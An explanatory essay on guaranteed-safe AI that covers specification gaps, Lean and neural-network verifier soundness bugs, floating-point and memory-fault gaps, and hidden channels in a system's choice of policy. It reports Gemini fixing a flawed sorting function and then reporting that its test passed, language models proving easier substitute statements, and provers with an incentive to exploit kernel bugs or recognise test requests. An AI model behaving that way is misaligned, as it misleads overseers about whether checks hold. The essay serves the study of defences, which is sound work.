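The highest-scoring option must set every omitted attribute to its minimum. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources, which could be used to increase a scored attribute and raise the score.

For example, suppose a controller divides 100 hours of maintenance between city and rural lines. People value both, with diminishing returns, so the real value is √c + √r for c hours in the city and r hours in the countryside, but the score counts only √c.

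| City hours | Rural hours | Score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 70 | 30 | 8.37 | 13.84 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

As city hours increase from 20 to 50, the score and the real value both rise. Past 50 hours, the score keeps rising while the real value falls, and the maximizer stops only when the rural lines get no maintenance. The loss depends on how much the last few rural hours were worth, and it could be far greater than the table suggests if the rural lines fail completely without maintenance.

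A safety specification can prevent this because it sets a limit that no score can outweigh. If the rural lines must get at least 30 hours, the maximizer chooses 70 and 30, and the real value is 13.84. The engineers need such a limit only for attributes whose loss would be unacceptable. The score and the specification can both ignore the colour of the maintenance vans, for example, because the vans may then be painted the cheapest colour, which would harm nobody.

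The argument applies in full to any unacceptable harm the specification omits. If neither the score nor the specification covers rest for maintenance crews, and tired crews are cheaper, the maximizer will choose tired crews, and some of them may be electrocuted. The specification can also set a floor on the wrong quantity, such as the maintenance hours that rural crews log. A controller may then meet the floor by sending those crews to lines that need no work.

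Limits that are acceptable one at a time may not be acceptable together. Suppose hospitals, water pumps and telephone masts may each lose power for ten minutes a day, since each has some backup. The cheapest controller might cut off all three in the same ten minutes every evening, when electricity costs most. A hospital could then have no water and no way to call an ambulance. Ordinary controllers would rarely do this, but a maximizer simultaneously pushes every limit that saves money, so the specification has to be acceptable when all its limits are reached together.

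The argument is weaker where its assumptions fail. If damaging an attribute saves no resources, doing so doesn't raise the score, although nothing protects the attribute either. Capping the score would make the second assumption false, at least once the policy had reached the cap.

### Persuasion that damages judgment

A policy might score higher by undermining human judgment. For example, a grid controller that can message households could lower the evening peak in demand by frightening people about blackouts. A much more capable system might change people's beliefs about many things at once, and they might be glad it had.

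A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* considered AI-powered "memetic warfare", a contest of ideas that leaves everyone effectively insane, one of the hardest catastrophes to specify. To check whether an AI-generated argument is leading people astray, the commenter argued, a specification would need to define what is wrong according to either people's actual values or correct philosophical reasoning. We have no formal definition of either. If this is right, excluding every catastrophe is no easier than encoding human values, at least for systems that can influence what people think.

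The objection also matters for Dalrymple's shutdown timer, which lets people change course periodically. He says this depends on a specification good enough to keep most people "physically and mentally intact". If a policy damaged people's judgment, they might renew that policy.

Dalrymple replied by separating accidents from misuse. In his architecture, the powerful AI system may only submit a policy with an argument that the policy meets the specification in the model. That claim is purely descriptive, so the system never argues with people about what is good. People settle questions of value earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants no smarter than they are.

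That protects the people who check the proof, but it doesn't directly protect everyone else from the policy once it runs. Dalrymple relied on two other safeguards for that, the list's penalty for diverging from the status quo (the world without powerful AI) and the model's uncertainty about human behaviour. He conceded that someone could deliberately replace the uncertain model with a detailed model of how nervous systems respond to language. The resulting policy would probably try to persuade people, but he treated this as misuse, to be prevented by controlling who can build such systems.

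The commenter replied with the objection about butterfly effects. Without a definition of "divergence", nobody can tell whether the penalty would allow butterfly effects and still forbid propaganda. Another participant suggested that propaganda might be unnecessary, because the plan already requires global agreement, and that a short time limit makes changing people's values less useful. This participant accepted that some interference with values would happen anyway.

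In a separate discussion, davidad describes an objective that could fill part of this gap. It compares the outcomes under the policy with the status-quo outcomes *in which the goal happens to be met anyway*. Suppose the goal is to keep evening demand within capacity. Without any AI system, this happens on many evenings, and on 2% of those evenings there is widespread alarm about blackouts. A controller that uses batteries leaves the figure at 2%, so its divergence on this point is zero. If a controller that sends frightening messages raises it to 60%, a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

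0.6 × ln(0.6/0.02) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.98) ≈ 1.7.

This comparison doesn't penalize achieving the goal. It also compares probabilities instead of particular histories, which makes the butterfly objection much weaker. A battery may change which evening a given family stays in, and through that countless later events, but the chance of widespread alarm stays the same.

But the calculation works only because the model has a variable for alarm. Without one, the frightening controller would also score zero. To detect damaged judgment, the model would need a variable for that too, and someone would have to define when a change of mind counts as damage, because a person persuaded by a good argument also diverges from the status quo. The commenter's original problem therefore remains, since someone still has to choose what to compare.

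The uncertain model of people doesn't solve this either. If the model allows any response to a message and the specification forbids damaging people's judgment, the verifier has to reject every policy that sends messages. If the specification doesn't mention judgment, the verifier can approve a policy that damages it, however uncertain the model is.

davidad has largely accepted the first option. He calls psychological harm a weak point of boundaries, since even ordinary advertising is "already pretty bad" and may not pierce one. One remedy he suggests is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. AI supervisors of about human ability would reject any action that someone could meaningfully interpret as a message. Another is to adopt a formal criterion for deception, but this requires treating people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he says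 is not fully accurate science.

Even a system that never talks might hide messages in the details of an engineering design. If 1,024 different designs satisfy the specification, choosing one of them can convey 10 bits. davidad would like proofs that the accepted design is unique, so that the system has no choice to make. Failing that, he would like a limit of perhaps 2 bits a day, which is 730 bits a year, or about 90 characters of plain text. Most real tasks have far too many acceptable solutions for either, so he also proposes choosing among them almost at random.

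For general-purpose chatbots of about human ability or above, davidad thinks solving "ambitious value alignment" is probably necessary for safety, which is nearly what the commenter said. He also thinks the economy can grow enormously without such chatbots, through narrow systems whose specifications people have agreed on. A ban on communication seems workable for a controller that only operates switches, but it would exclude much of what people now use AI for.

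Dalrymple has since become more optimistic about AI, partly for reasons that have little to do with specifications. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he puts the chance of doom at 5% and hopes for councils of five to thirty-one diverse AI centres of power, in which no single defector would matter.

### When the formal statement is not the intended one

Much smaller specifications go wrong too. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement and runs extremely fast, so a search for the fastest verified function would quickly find it. The programmer should also have required the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

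Hatfield-Dodds says that formal methods face a substantial difficulty at each gap between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof can show that the implementation meets the specification, but not that the specification captures the properties people care about.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, from the essay *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, describes several ways to prove the wrong thing. Someone may define a concept so that the theorem becomes trivial. A proof that a translated program behaves like the original may assume that the program finishes, so it is basically useless if finishing was in doubt. An AI system may also replace the problem with a different one. In the essay's own experiment, an early version of Google's Gemini was given a deliberately flawed sorting function and asked to write a test for it.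 Gemini corrected the function while writing the test, ran it on the corrected version and reported that it passed. The experiment didn't involve a proof, but the same substitution would make a proof worthless.

Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, reports this problem in mathematics. Language models sometimes replace a question with one that is easier to prove, without proving that the two are equivalent, and sometimes the two questions are not equivalent. He prefers models that display their reasoning, because he can see how they interpreted his question.

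These are anecdotes, and neither Jones nor the essay gives an error rate. To measure one, a study would need a sample of informal requirements, the formal statements that AI systems wrote for them, and experts to judge whether each statement matches its requirement without knowing whether it had been proved. It should also report the error rate among the proved statements separately, since that could be much higher than the rate among all statements.

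Suppose 5 of 100 formal statements are weaker than intended, and a prover succeeds on 90% of these, because weak statements are easier to prove, but on only 20% of the correct ones. On average it proves 4.5 weak statements and 19 correct ones, so about 19% of its proofs establish less than people wanted. A better prover that also succeeded on 90% of the correct statements would reduce this to 5%. But if the AI system writes the statements itself and gets credit for every proof, a stronger search may make the problem worse, because it can find statements that are easy to prove and still look right.

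This is a good reason for people to keep control of the statement. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that the verifier should check the answer while a person checks the question, and that deciding what to ask may be the part people can't hand over. A commenter on the essay already works this way in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible so that any mistakes in them are ordinary human ones and not the result of manipulation. Human mistakes can still be dangerous, since a strong search may exploit them later, but the search didn't produce them.

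AI systems can help without writing the final specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to criticize specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the grid, one engineer might write "no outage lasts more than ten minutes" and another "no customer loses power for more than ten minutes a day". An AI system could point out that the first rule allows a customer to lose power for nine minutes every hour but the second does not, and the engineers would see which rule they meant.

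Developers could also require policies to satisfy several specifications written by separate teams. If each team overlooks 10% of the serious harms and their oversights are independent, two teams together overlook only 1%. But teams with similar training will tend to forget the same things, and comparing their specifications can't reveal a harm that both left out.

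## The verifier must never accept a false claim

The verifier's soundness looks like the easiest of the four premises to secure, but it is not guaranteed. In 2026, people working with AI systems got some of the most trusted proof checkers to accept contradictions. The premise looks easy because whether a policy meets a given specification in a given model is a purely mathematical question, and a short program can often check the answer even when finding it takes an enormous search. The world model and the specification, by contrast, have to match the real grid and what people would find unacceptable.

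### Hard to find, easy to check

The small grid model with "normal" and "strained" hours shows how short a check can be. In the worst case, the grid had a 2% chance of becoming strained, a 30% chance of staying strained, and a 4 in 10 million chance of a large blackout in a strained hour. The yearly limit for a large blackout was 1 in 10,000.

A certificate for this model gives every state a number, which may depend on n, the number of hours left in the year. One that works, in units of a ten-billionth, is:

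- 112n for a normal state;
- 112n + 5,600 for a strained state;
- 10 billion, which stands for 1, once a large blackout has happened.

To check it, a program does three sums:

1. The year begins in a normal state with 8,760 hours left, so the first number is 8,760 × 112 = 981,120. That is below 1,000,000, which stands for the limit of 1 in 10,000.
2. During a normal hour, the number loses 112 because an hour has passed. It gains at most 2% of 5,600 on average, which is also 112, so it doesn't grow.
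3. During a strained hour, the risk of a blackout adds at most 4,000 on average. The passing hour and the 70% chance of recovery take away 112 + 3,920 = 4,032, so the number shrinks.

The yearly risk is therefore at most 0.98 in 10,000. A prover (whatever searches for certificates) might propose 100 and 5,000 instead of 112 and 5,600 to get a smaller upper bound. The third sum would then fail, because 100 + 3,500 is less than 4,000, and the checker would reject the certificate.

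If a programmer forgets the third sum, a prover can propose 0 and 0, which passes the other two and "proves" that there is no risk at all. The same certificate works for every controller, no matter how dangerous it makes a strained hour, so the program gives no protection against a prover that finds the omission.

Most safety claims need more varied reasoning than three sums, so developers would like to use general *proof assistants* such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). A person chooses the statement to prove, and a person or an AI system then proposes a proof, usually with the help of a large amount of software that fills in routine steps. This produces a complete formal proof in which every step applies one of a fixed set of rules. A much smaller program called the *kernel* checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof.

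In Lean and Rocq, a statement is a *type* and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel checks proofs much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a word. If the convenient software has a bug, or the AI system invents a step, the kernel should reject the result. Only the kernel, the statement, and the machinery the kernel runs on have to be right.

### One contradiction proves everything

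Proof assistants have a statement called False, which should have no proof. If a kernel accepts a proof of False, it will accept a proof of any other statement.

Suppose someone has proved both P and not-P, for some statement P. From P, they can prove "P or the controller is safe", because an "or" statement needs only one true side. But not-P rules out the first side, which leaves "the controller is safe". The argument uses no facts about the controller, so it could prove "the controller is unsafe" equally well.

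This makes a kernel bug different from most errors in a world model. A model that is wrong about one power line lets through policies that exploit that error, whereas a proof of False lets through every policy, so the verifier no longer restricts the maximizer. The delivery drone would fly route B on every trip, with a crash risk of up to 3% instead of 1%, even if its world model and specification were perfect.

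Training a prover to get proofs accepted gives it a strong incentive to find a kernel bug that lets it prove False, because every claim follows from False. Developers could check for this by sometimes also requesting a proof of a claim's negation. A sound kernel never accepts both a claim and its negation, so two accepted proofs would reveal a fault. This would catch a prover that exploits the bug indiscriminately, but not one that can recognize which requests are tests.

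### What AI-assisted search found in 2026

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a second checker for Lean written in Lean itself, Lean's designers hoped that a simple kernel would protect them from the unsoundness periodically reported in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features. They also pointed to several external checkers as a safeguard. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the release history of Lean 3, the previous version.

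AI-assisted search at first seemed to confirm the difference. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with expert help, found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel.

About four months after Lean's clean result, the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (22 July 2026) described a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel checked ordinary definitions and theorems for undefined variables, but it failed to check one other kind of definition. The fix adds the missing check.

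That bug was fairly mild. To exploit it, a malicious program has to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already has more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. For proofs that may have been written to deceive, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which checks the proof separately and isn't affected by the bug.

The second July bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it in full. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described the episode in a postmortem, and skybrian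 posted long extracts from it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The fault was again a missing check. When Lean defines certain data types inside other data types, the kernel builds a simplified copy and checks that. Some parameters disappear from the copy because nothing in it uses them, so the kernel never checked whether they made sense. The repaired kernel checks them. Lean's usual front end would have caught the bad parameters, but a program can send definitions directly to the kernel. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, comparator did not protect against the fault this time.

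More faults followed as the developers and outside researchers kept looking. Lean's notes for the August release list three further soundness bugs, one of which also affects people who use comparator. The September release closes three more routes to False. According to Lean's notes, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found to be equal and chained those results together. Its answer to one question could therefore depend on which questions had come before. It now remembers only the exact pairs it has compared.
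- When the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a statement or a piece of data, it carried on as if it were data and skipped a safeguard. It now rejects such cases.
- A counter that tracks the use of memory could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. The counter now freezes at its maximum.

The last one was a fault in the software that runs the kernel, not in the kernel's rules. The September release also requires a newer version of an arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases. A kernel's trusted base therefore includes software outside the kernel. Another fault, which concerns how proved code differs from executed code, can make a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem look checked, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) classes it as separate from kernel soundness issues.

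De Moura emphasizes that the Collatz bug was an error in the program, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. That is reassuring, since programmers can fix a missing check in an hour, while a contradiction in the logic might invalidate years of mathematics. The September faults also need a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician checking her own honest proofs is very unlikely to run into them.

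Guaranteed-safe AI is the more worrying case, because the proofs come from an untrusted system and the kernel has to withstand a deliberate search for bugs. The change between March and July also suggests that a failed search for bugs is weak evidence that none exist. The searches involved different models and different people, so it is unclear how much of the change came from better AI. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Collatz fix, suspects that models strong enough to find this bug had recently become available.

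### How independent the independent checkers are

De Moura responds to the Collatz bug by arguing that the defence is to use several independent checkers. The main external checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Kumar's disproof got past both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, but it needed two unrelated bugs. Nanoda checked the parameter that the official kernel ignored, but it didn't verify a name inside a certain kind of expression, and the disproof had such an expression there. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people keep both checkers up to date.

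The later bugs allow a slightly broader test of this defence. The table covers the faults that can matter even when someone checks an untrusted proof separately.

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | Release with the fix | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz bug) | July | yes, unless the proof also exploited nanoda's own bug |
| Unrecognized form of a logical statement | August | yes |
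| Chained comparisons | September | yes |
| Statement treated as data | September | no, it accepted the same false proof |
| Overflowing memory counter | September | yes, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

A second checker stopped most of these faults, but not all. The fourth is the most troubling because nanoda is a separate program written in another language and still had the same gap, so a single false proof passed both checkers without combining two tricks.

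Some other checkers are less independent. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many checkers on the same tests. Its page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes the checker from *Lean4Lean* as "not really an independent implementation", since it derives directly from the official kernel. It therefore had the Collatz bug, although Lean's developers believe that it lacks the fault that nanoda shared in September. In February, when the Arena had five checkers, Breitner (2026) counted only three as serious and complete: the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda. Kumar's disproof passed the official kernel and a slightly old version of nanoda, and it would probably have passed lean4lean, which had the same fault as the official kernel. Anyone who had last updated all three in mid-July might have seen all three accept the disproof.

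The Arena has grown since then. Its *Test "nested-unused-param"* gives a version of the Collatz exploit to 19 checkers, and 15 now reject it. Of the other four, one declines the test, one crashes, and two accept the exploit: an old version of the official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking it. The 15 rejections are not all independent, because checkers can share code. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes another program on the site as a modified copy of nanoda, and such a copy inherits any gap in the original code that its author didn't change. Passing this test also shows only that a checker handles a bug that is now well known.

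Using several checkers makes accepting a false claim less likely, but the protection can be much weaker than their random error rates suggest. If two checkers each accept one random false proof in a million, and their errors are unrelated, both accept only one in a trillion. But a search isn't limited to random proofs, and it needs only one that fools both checkers, however rare such proofs are. It can succeed if each checker has a bug that it can find and one proof can trigger both bugs. If each checker independently has a 50% chance of containing a suitable bug, the chance that both do is 25%. With three checkers, the chance that all do is 12.5%.

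A second checker also adds to the attacker's work rather than multiplying it. If it takes 100 hours to find a bug in each checker, defeating two takes 200 hours plus the time to combine the bugs. The Collatz disproof shows that bugs can be combined this way. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that nanoda's bug had been reported shortly before, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. If it had, finding the second bug may have taken almost no work.

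Besides adding checkers, developers of guaranteed-safe AI could accept only a narrow kind of certificate. The three sums for the small grid need no nested data types, so a checker written for such sums has no code in which the Collatz bug could occur. Developers could also keep one checker away from the prover and never train on its verdicts, just as engineers hold back some tests from a search. This safeguard is weaker if the checker is public, because a capable prover could study its code.

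Certificates are also useful because operators can store them. When someone finds a kernel bug, the operator can run every stored certificate through the repaired kernel and withdraw any policy whose certificate no longer passes. Rechecking takes much less work than searching for the proofs again, but it comes too late if a policy has already caused harm.

### Verifiers that give no certificate

If the policy is a neural network, developers often use a specialized verifier to try to show that every input in some region produces an acceptable output. For example, they might try to show that a controller's command stays within limits for all voltage readings within 1% of a measured value. There are too many possible readings to test one by one, so the verifier calculates with ranges.

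Suppose a network computes max(0, x) twice and subtracts one result from the other. The output is always 0. But if x lies between 0 and 1, each result also lies between 0 and 1, and a verifier that treats them separately can conclude only that the output is between −1 and 1. If it splits the range of x in half and bounds the output on each half separately, it gets −0.5 to 0.5. Further splitting brings the bounds as close to 0 as needed. This method, called *branch and bound*, is sound as long as every range contains all the values that can occur. If a programming error makes the range at one layer too narrow, every later range may be wrong too.

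It is difficult to test whether a verifier accepts false claims, since nobody knows the right answers to hard problems. In the field's 2023 annual competition, a verifier called Marabou reported verifying an entire set of image-recognition problems. No other entrant had found a counterexample in that set, but the claims later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this problem by building networks with known flaws. They trained each network to give a wrong answer at a few secret inputs and right answers everywhere else, including at any inputs an automated attack found during training. They then attacked the finished networks much harder and kept only the secret inputs that the attacks had missed, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. A verifier must have a bug if it reports that a region containing one of them is safe.

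Three established verifiers accepted false claims. In one of its two main settings, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all ten regions with planted flaws in two networks that average neighbouring values. NeuralSAT did the same. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29 of 30 regions in three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou wrongly verified no regions, though neither supports all the networks.

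α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both relied on a software library that assumed averaging windows have no overlaps or gaps between them. When they did, the library gave wrong ranges without warning. Using one verifier to check the other would not have exposed the bug, which the library's developers have since fixed. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimization program.

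The most recent competition took place in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report wrong or unsupported answers for eight of the thirteen tools on the main set of problems:

| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
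| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both false proofs and cases in which a tool reported a violation but gave no valid counterexample. The second kind of mistake would only keep a safe policy off the grid. Agate, an unfinished tool, produced no valid counterexamples, so most of its 955 penalties are probably of this kind. The column can also miss false proofs, because when tools disagree, the organizers require a counterexample from the tool that reports a violation. A tool that falsely claims safety is therefore not penalized if no other tool can produce a counterexample.

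Planted flaws help with this second problem, and the competition now includes a set of 60 problems based on the work of Zhou and colleagues. NeuralSAT received 8 of its penalties on this set. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the set, and its tool solved 59 of the problems but received its only penalty of the main competition on the other. Publishing such tests makes them less informative over time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) disclosed that every problem in the set had a counterexample, so a tool could have avoided false claims by never calling anything safe. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary problems to prevent this, and in 2026 several tools verified 14 of the 60 without a penalty.

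The scoring also allows more error than a safety guarantee could. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score if it is right more than 15 times in 16. That may be sensible for a contest, but a grid operator who installed controllers on the same terms could have one unsafe controller in every 17.

An average error rate over contest problems, here about 0.03% (one penalty against 3,164 solved problems), is a poor guide to whether the verifier would correctly judge the policy a maximizer would pick. While the averaging bug was still in the library, a search for controllers that scored well and passed verification could have favoured unsafe networks with overlapping windows because they passed more easily.

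Certificates could remove much of this risk. The competition currently requires evidence only when a tool reports a violation, which is the less dangerous kind of answer. The tool must then supply an input that anyone can run through the network. Ladner and colleagues name proofs of safety as a longer-term goal for the competition. According to Zhou and colleagues, the verifiers that already produce checkable proofs are each tied to a particular underlying tool, so they can't certify the results of most other verifiers.

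Vibecheck, which came second without a penalty, shows why such proofs are becoming more important. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote much of the program from informal instructions. Until a small checker can confirm its results, anyone who relies on its safety claims has to trust the whole program.

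## The proof must describe the system that is actually running

Even a sound verifier can check something other than the system that runs. The theorem's fourth premise is that the policy running on the grid is the one the verifier accepted. Operators can rule out the simplest failure, installing the wrong file, by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed file with that of the verified one. But a proof is about a mathematical object, and the right file can still behave differently from that object once a compiler has translated it and a physical computer runs it.

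### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most neural network verifiers assume real arithmetic, in which numbers have unlimited precision. Computers use *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. The common 32-bit format has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. Subtracting first, or using the 64-bit format, gives 1.

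Rounding can break a property that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in many networks that computes x/(1 + |x|). It never decreases over the real numbers, but it can in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives 0.9374999. A proof that a grid controller never supplies less power when the load rises could therefore be correct over the real numbers but false for the controller actually running on the grid.

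Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to refute a verifier's claims. The verifier had certified certain images as *robust*, meaning that no small change to the pixels would change the network's label. Jia and Rinard dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched nearby for an image whose label rounding errors would change. They tried 64 images on five standard ways of running a network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, at least once with each of the five.

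No fixed safety margin is certain to be large enough to cover a network's rounding errors, because the network can amplify them. For this reason, Jia and Rinard reject the approach of verifying a slightly stronger claim than necessary to create such a margin.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows how much this depends on where the network came from. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only for image changes of about two millionths or less, far below the standard limits of 0.141 to 0.3. He also searched for ordinary images within those limits that would refute a certificate and found none.

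He then edited the networks by adding very large numbers that cancel out in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors in a computer. The digit-recognition network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray refuted 24 of those certificates at the standard limit. For a network that recognizes everyday objects, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. His search could have missed others.

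Murray made these edits deliberately, and his experiments don't show that ordinary training would produce anything similar. But a maximizer would favour such networks if large rounding errors happened to raise the task score, and a certifier that assumes real arithmetic couldn't detect those errors.

Murray's repair calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs and adds that amount to the margin by which the network must pass. This table gives the share of test cases certified on four tasks, with the networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column uses extra measurements from a 64-bit run to tighten the bound.

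| Task | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Everyday objects | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The repaired certifier rejects every certificate that Murray had refuted and takes only milliseconds per case. It loses few certificates except for everyday objects, where it loses a large share. With 64-bit numbers it loses none, but with 16-bit numbers it certifies nothing, which is a problem because AI hardware is often designed to favour short formats. Murray proved the theory behind the repair in Rocq, but the program that applies it includes about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

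The order of operations is harder to specify than the number format. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that were 98% accurate on some combinations of software and hardware and wrong about almost every image on others. All eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. Szász and colleagues think a verifier can solve this only by making strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed and known order of operations. Engineers would then have to ensure that the deployed computer follows that order, which would usually slow it down.

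Another option is to remove rounding errors. Suppose every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the hardware's error is never more than 0.004. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 then recovers the exact result on any machine. Jia and Rinard recommend networks that work this way, called *quantized* networks, but they noted in 2020 that researchers knew much less about training them to be robust.

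Engineers could also verify the program code directly, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight automatic tools for this on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11%, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

### Proved code and compiled code

The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published relied on a similar gap inside Lean. Some Lean functions have two versions, a logical definition that proofs use and compiled code that runs. The two versions disagreed for a function that extracts part of a text. When Trail of Bits asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole original.

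Lean has a command that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits used it to prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. A careful reader can catch this by asking Lean what the proof depends on, because the list will include an extra assumption.

But the disagreement matters for a deployed system even if nobody uses that command. An engineer could prove a valid theorem about a program that cuts up text, with no suspicious assumptions, and then run compiled code that does something else. The fault was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed the part that threatened memory safety within about three hours of the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

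Verified compilers can close much of this gap. "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers", which the seL4 project quotes, describes about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler tested in the study that had not been found to produce wrong code. For its own software, the seL4 team instead uses an automatic tool that, on some types of processor, proves that the finished machine code matches the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

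### What seL4 takes for granted

seL4 is the core of an operating system, and its proofs are among the strongest that exist for any software. They show that about 10,000 lines of code do exactly what their specification says. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave out, including:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors;
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the system up;
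- the management of the processor's caches and of the hardware that translates memory addresses;
- other devices that write directly to memory, which must be absent or well behaved;
- the hardware itself, which must match its specification and run within its operating conditions, with no tampering.

The proof that secrets don't leak also doesn't cover leaks through timing. For virtual memory, the team proved that the kernel meets certain conditions, but people have to judge whether the list of conditions is complete. Developers face the same difficulty with safety specifications.

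The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and start-up code. This is the project's own account, but it is unusually direct evidence of where errors remain after a successful proof. The team advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions rather than the logic or the proof checker.

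### When memory changes by itself

A cosmic ray or a hot chip can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1. Most flipped bits do little harm to ordinary software. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) cites an earlier study's estimate that a memory error in the program code of ssh, a widely used tool for secure connections, would compromise its security about 0.1% of the time.

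Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program to exploit such errors. It passed the automatic check meant to keep untrusted programs harmless, but if a single bit flipped in its data, it had about a 70% chance of taking control of the software that was supposed to confine it. The check was sound, but like all proofs of this kind, it assumed that the computer executes its instructions correctly. They warn that proof-carrying code has the same weakness. The two percentages come from different kinds of software, but the contrast is a good reason not to use ordinary programs to estimate the danger of hardware faults when an untrusted search supplies the program.

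Software can also cause the faults. In some memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row disturbs the rows beside it, an effect called *RowHammer*. *The RowHammer Problem and Other Issues We May Face* (2017) notes that this violates two basic rules: reading should change nothing, and writing should change only the intended address. A program can break both rules using only operations it has permission to perform.

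In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) deliberately flipped bits in the memory of a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most neural networks. They tested five image-recognition networks and found that a single flipped bit could reduce accuracy by 56% to 80%. If that happened to a grid controller, the certificate would still be valid for the original network, but the controller would be running a different one. They had switched off the memory's error correction, which can repair isolated flips but slows the chip down and leaves less usable memory. They didn't test whether the attack works with error correction on.

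Engineers can include random faults in the world model if they know how often the faults occur. This works less well for faults that software can cause, because a controller that uses memory in an unusual way may cause far more of them than ordinary controllers do.

### Information in the choice of an answer

The proof covers the policy but not the AI system that searched for it. That system could hide a message in its choice among acceptable policies, as with the 1,024 engineering designs. If there are N acceptable policies, the choice can carry log₂ N bits.

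Suppose a safe plan for the grid involves 40 substations, and each has four settings that work equally well. There are 4⁴⁰ acceptable plans, so the choice among them can encode 80 bits, or ten characters of text. A neural network with a million weights can encode a million bits, enough for about 20,000 words, if the last digit of each weight can be 0 or 1 without affecting safety.

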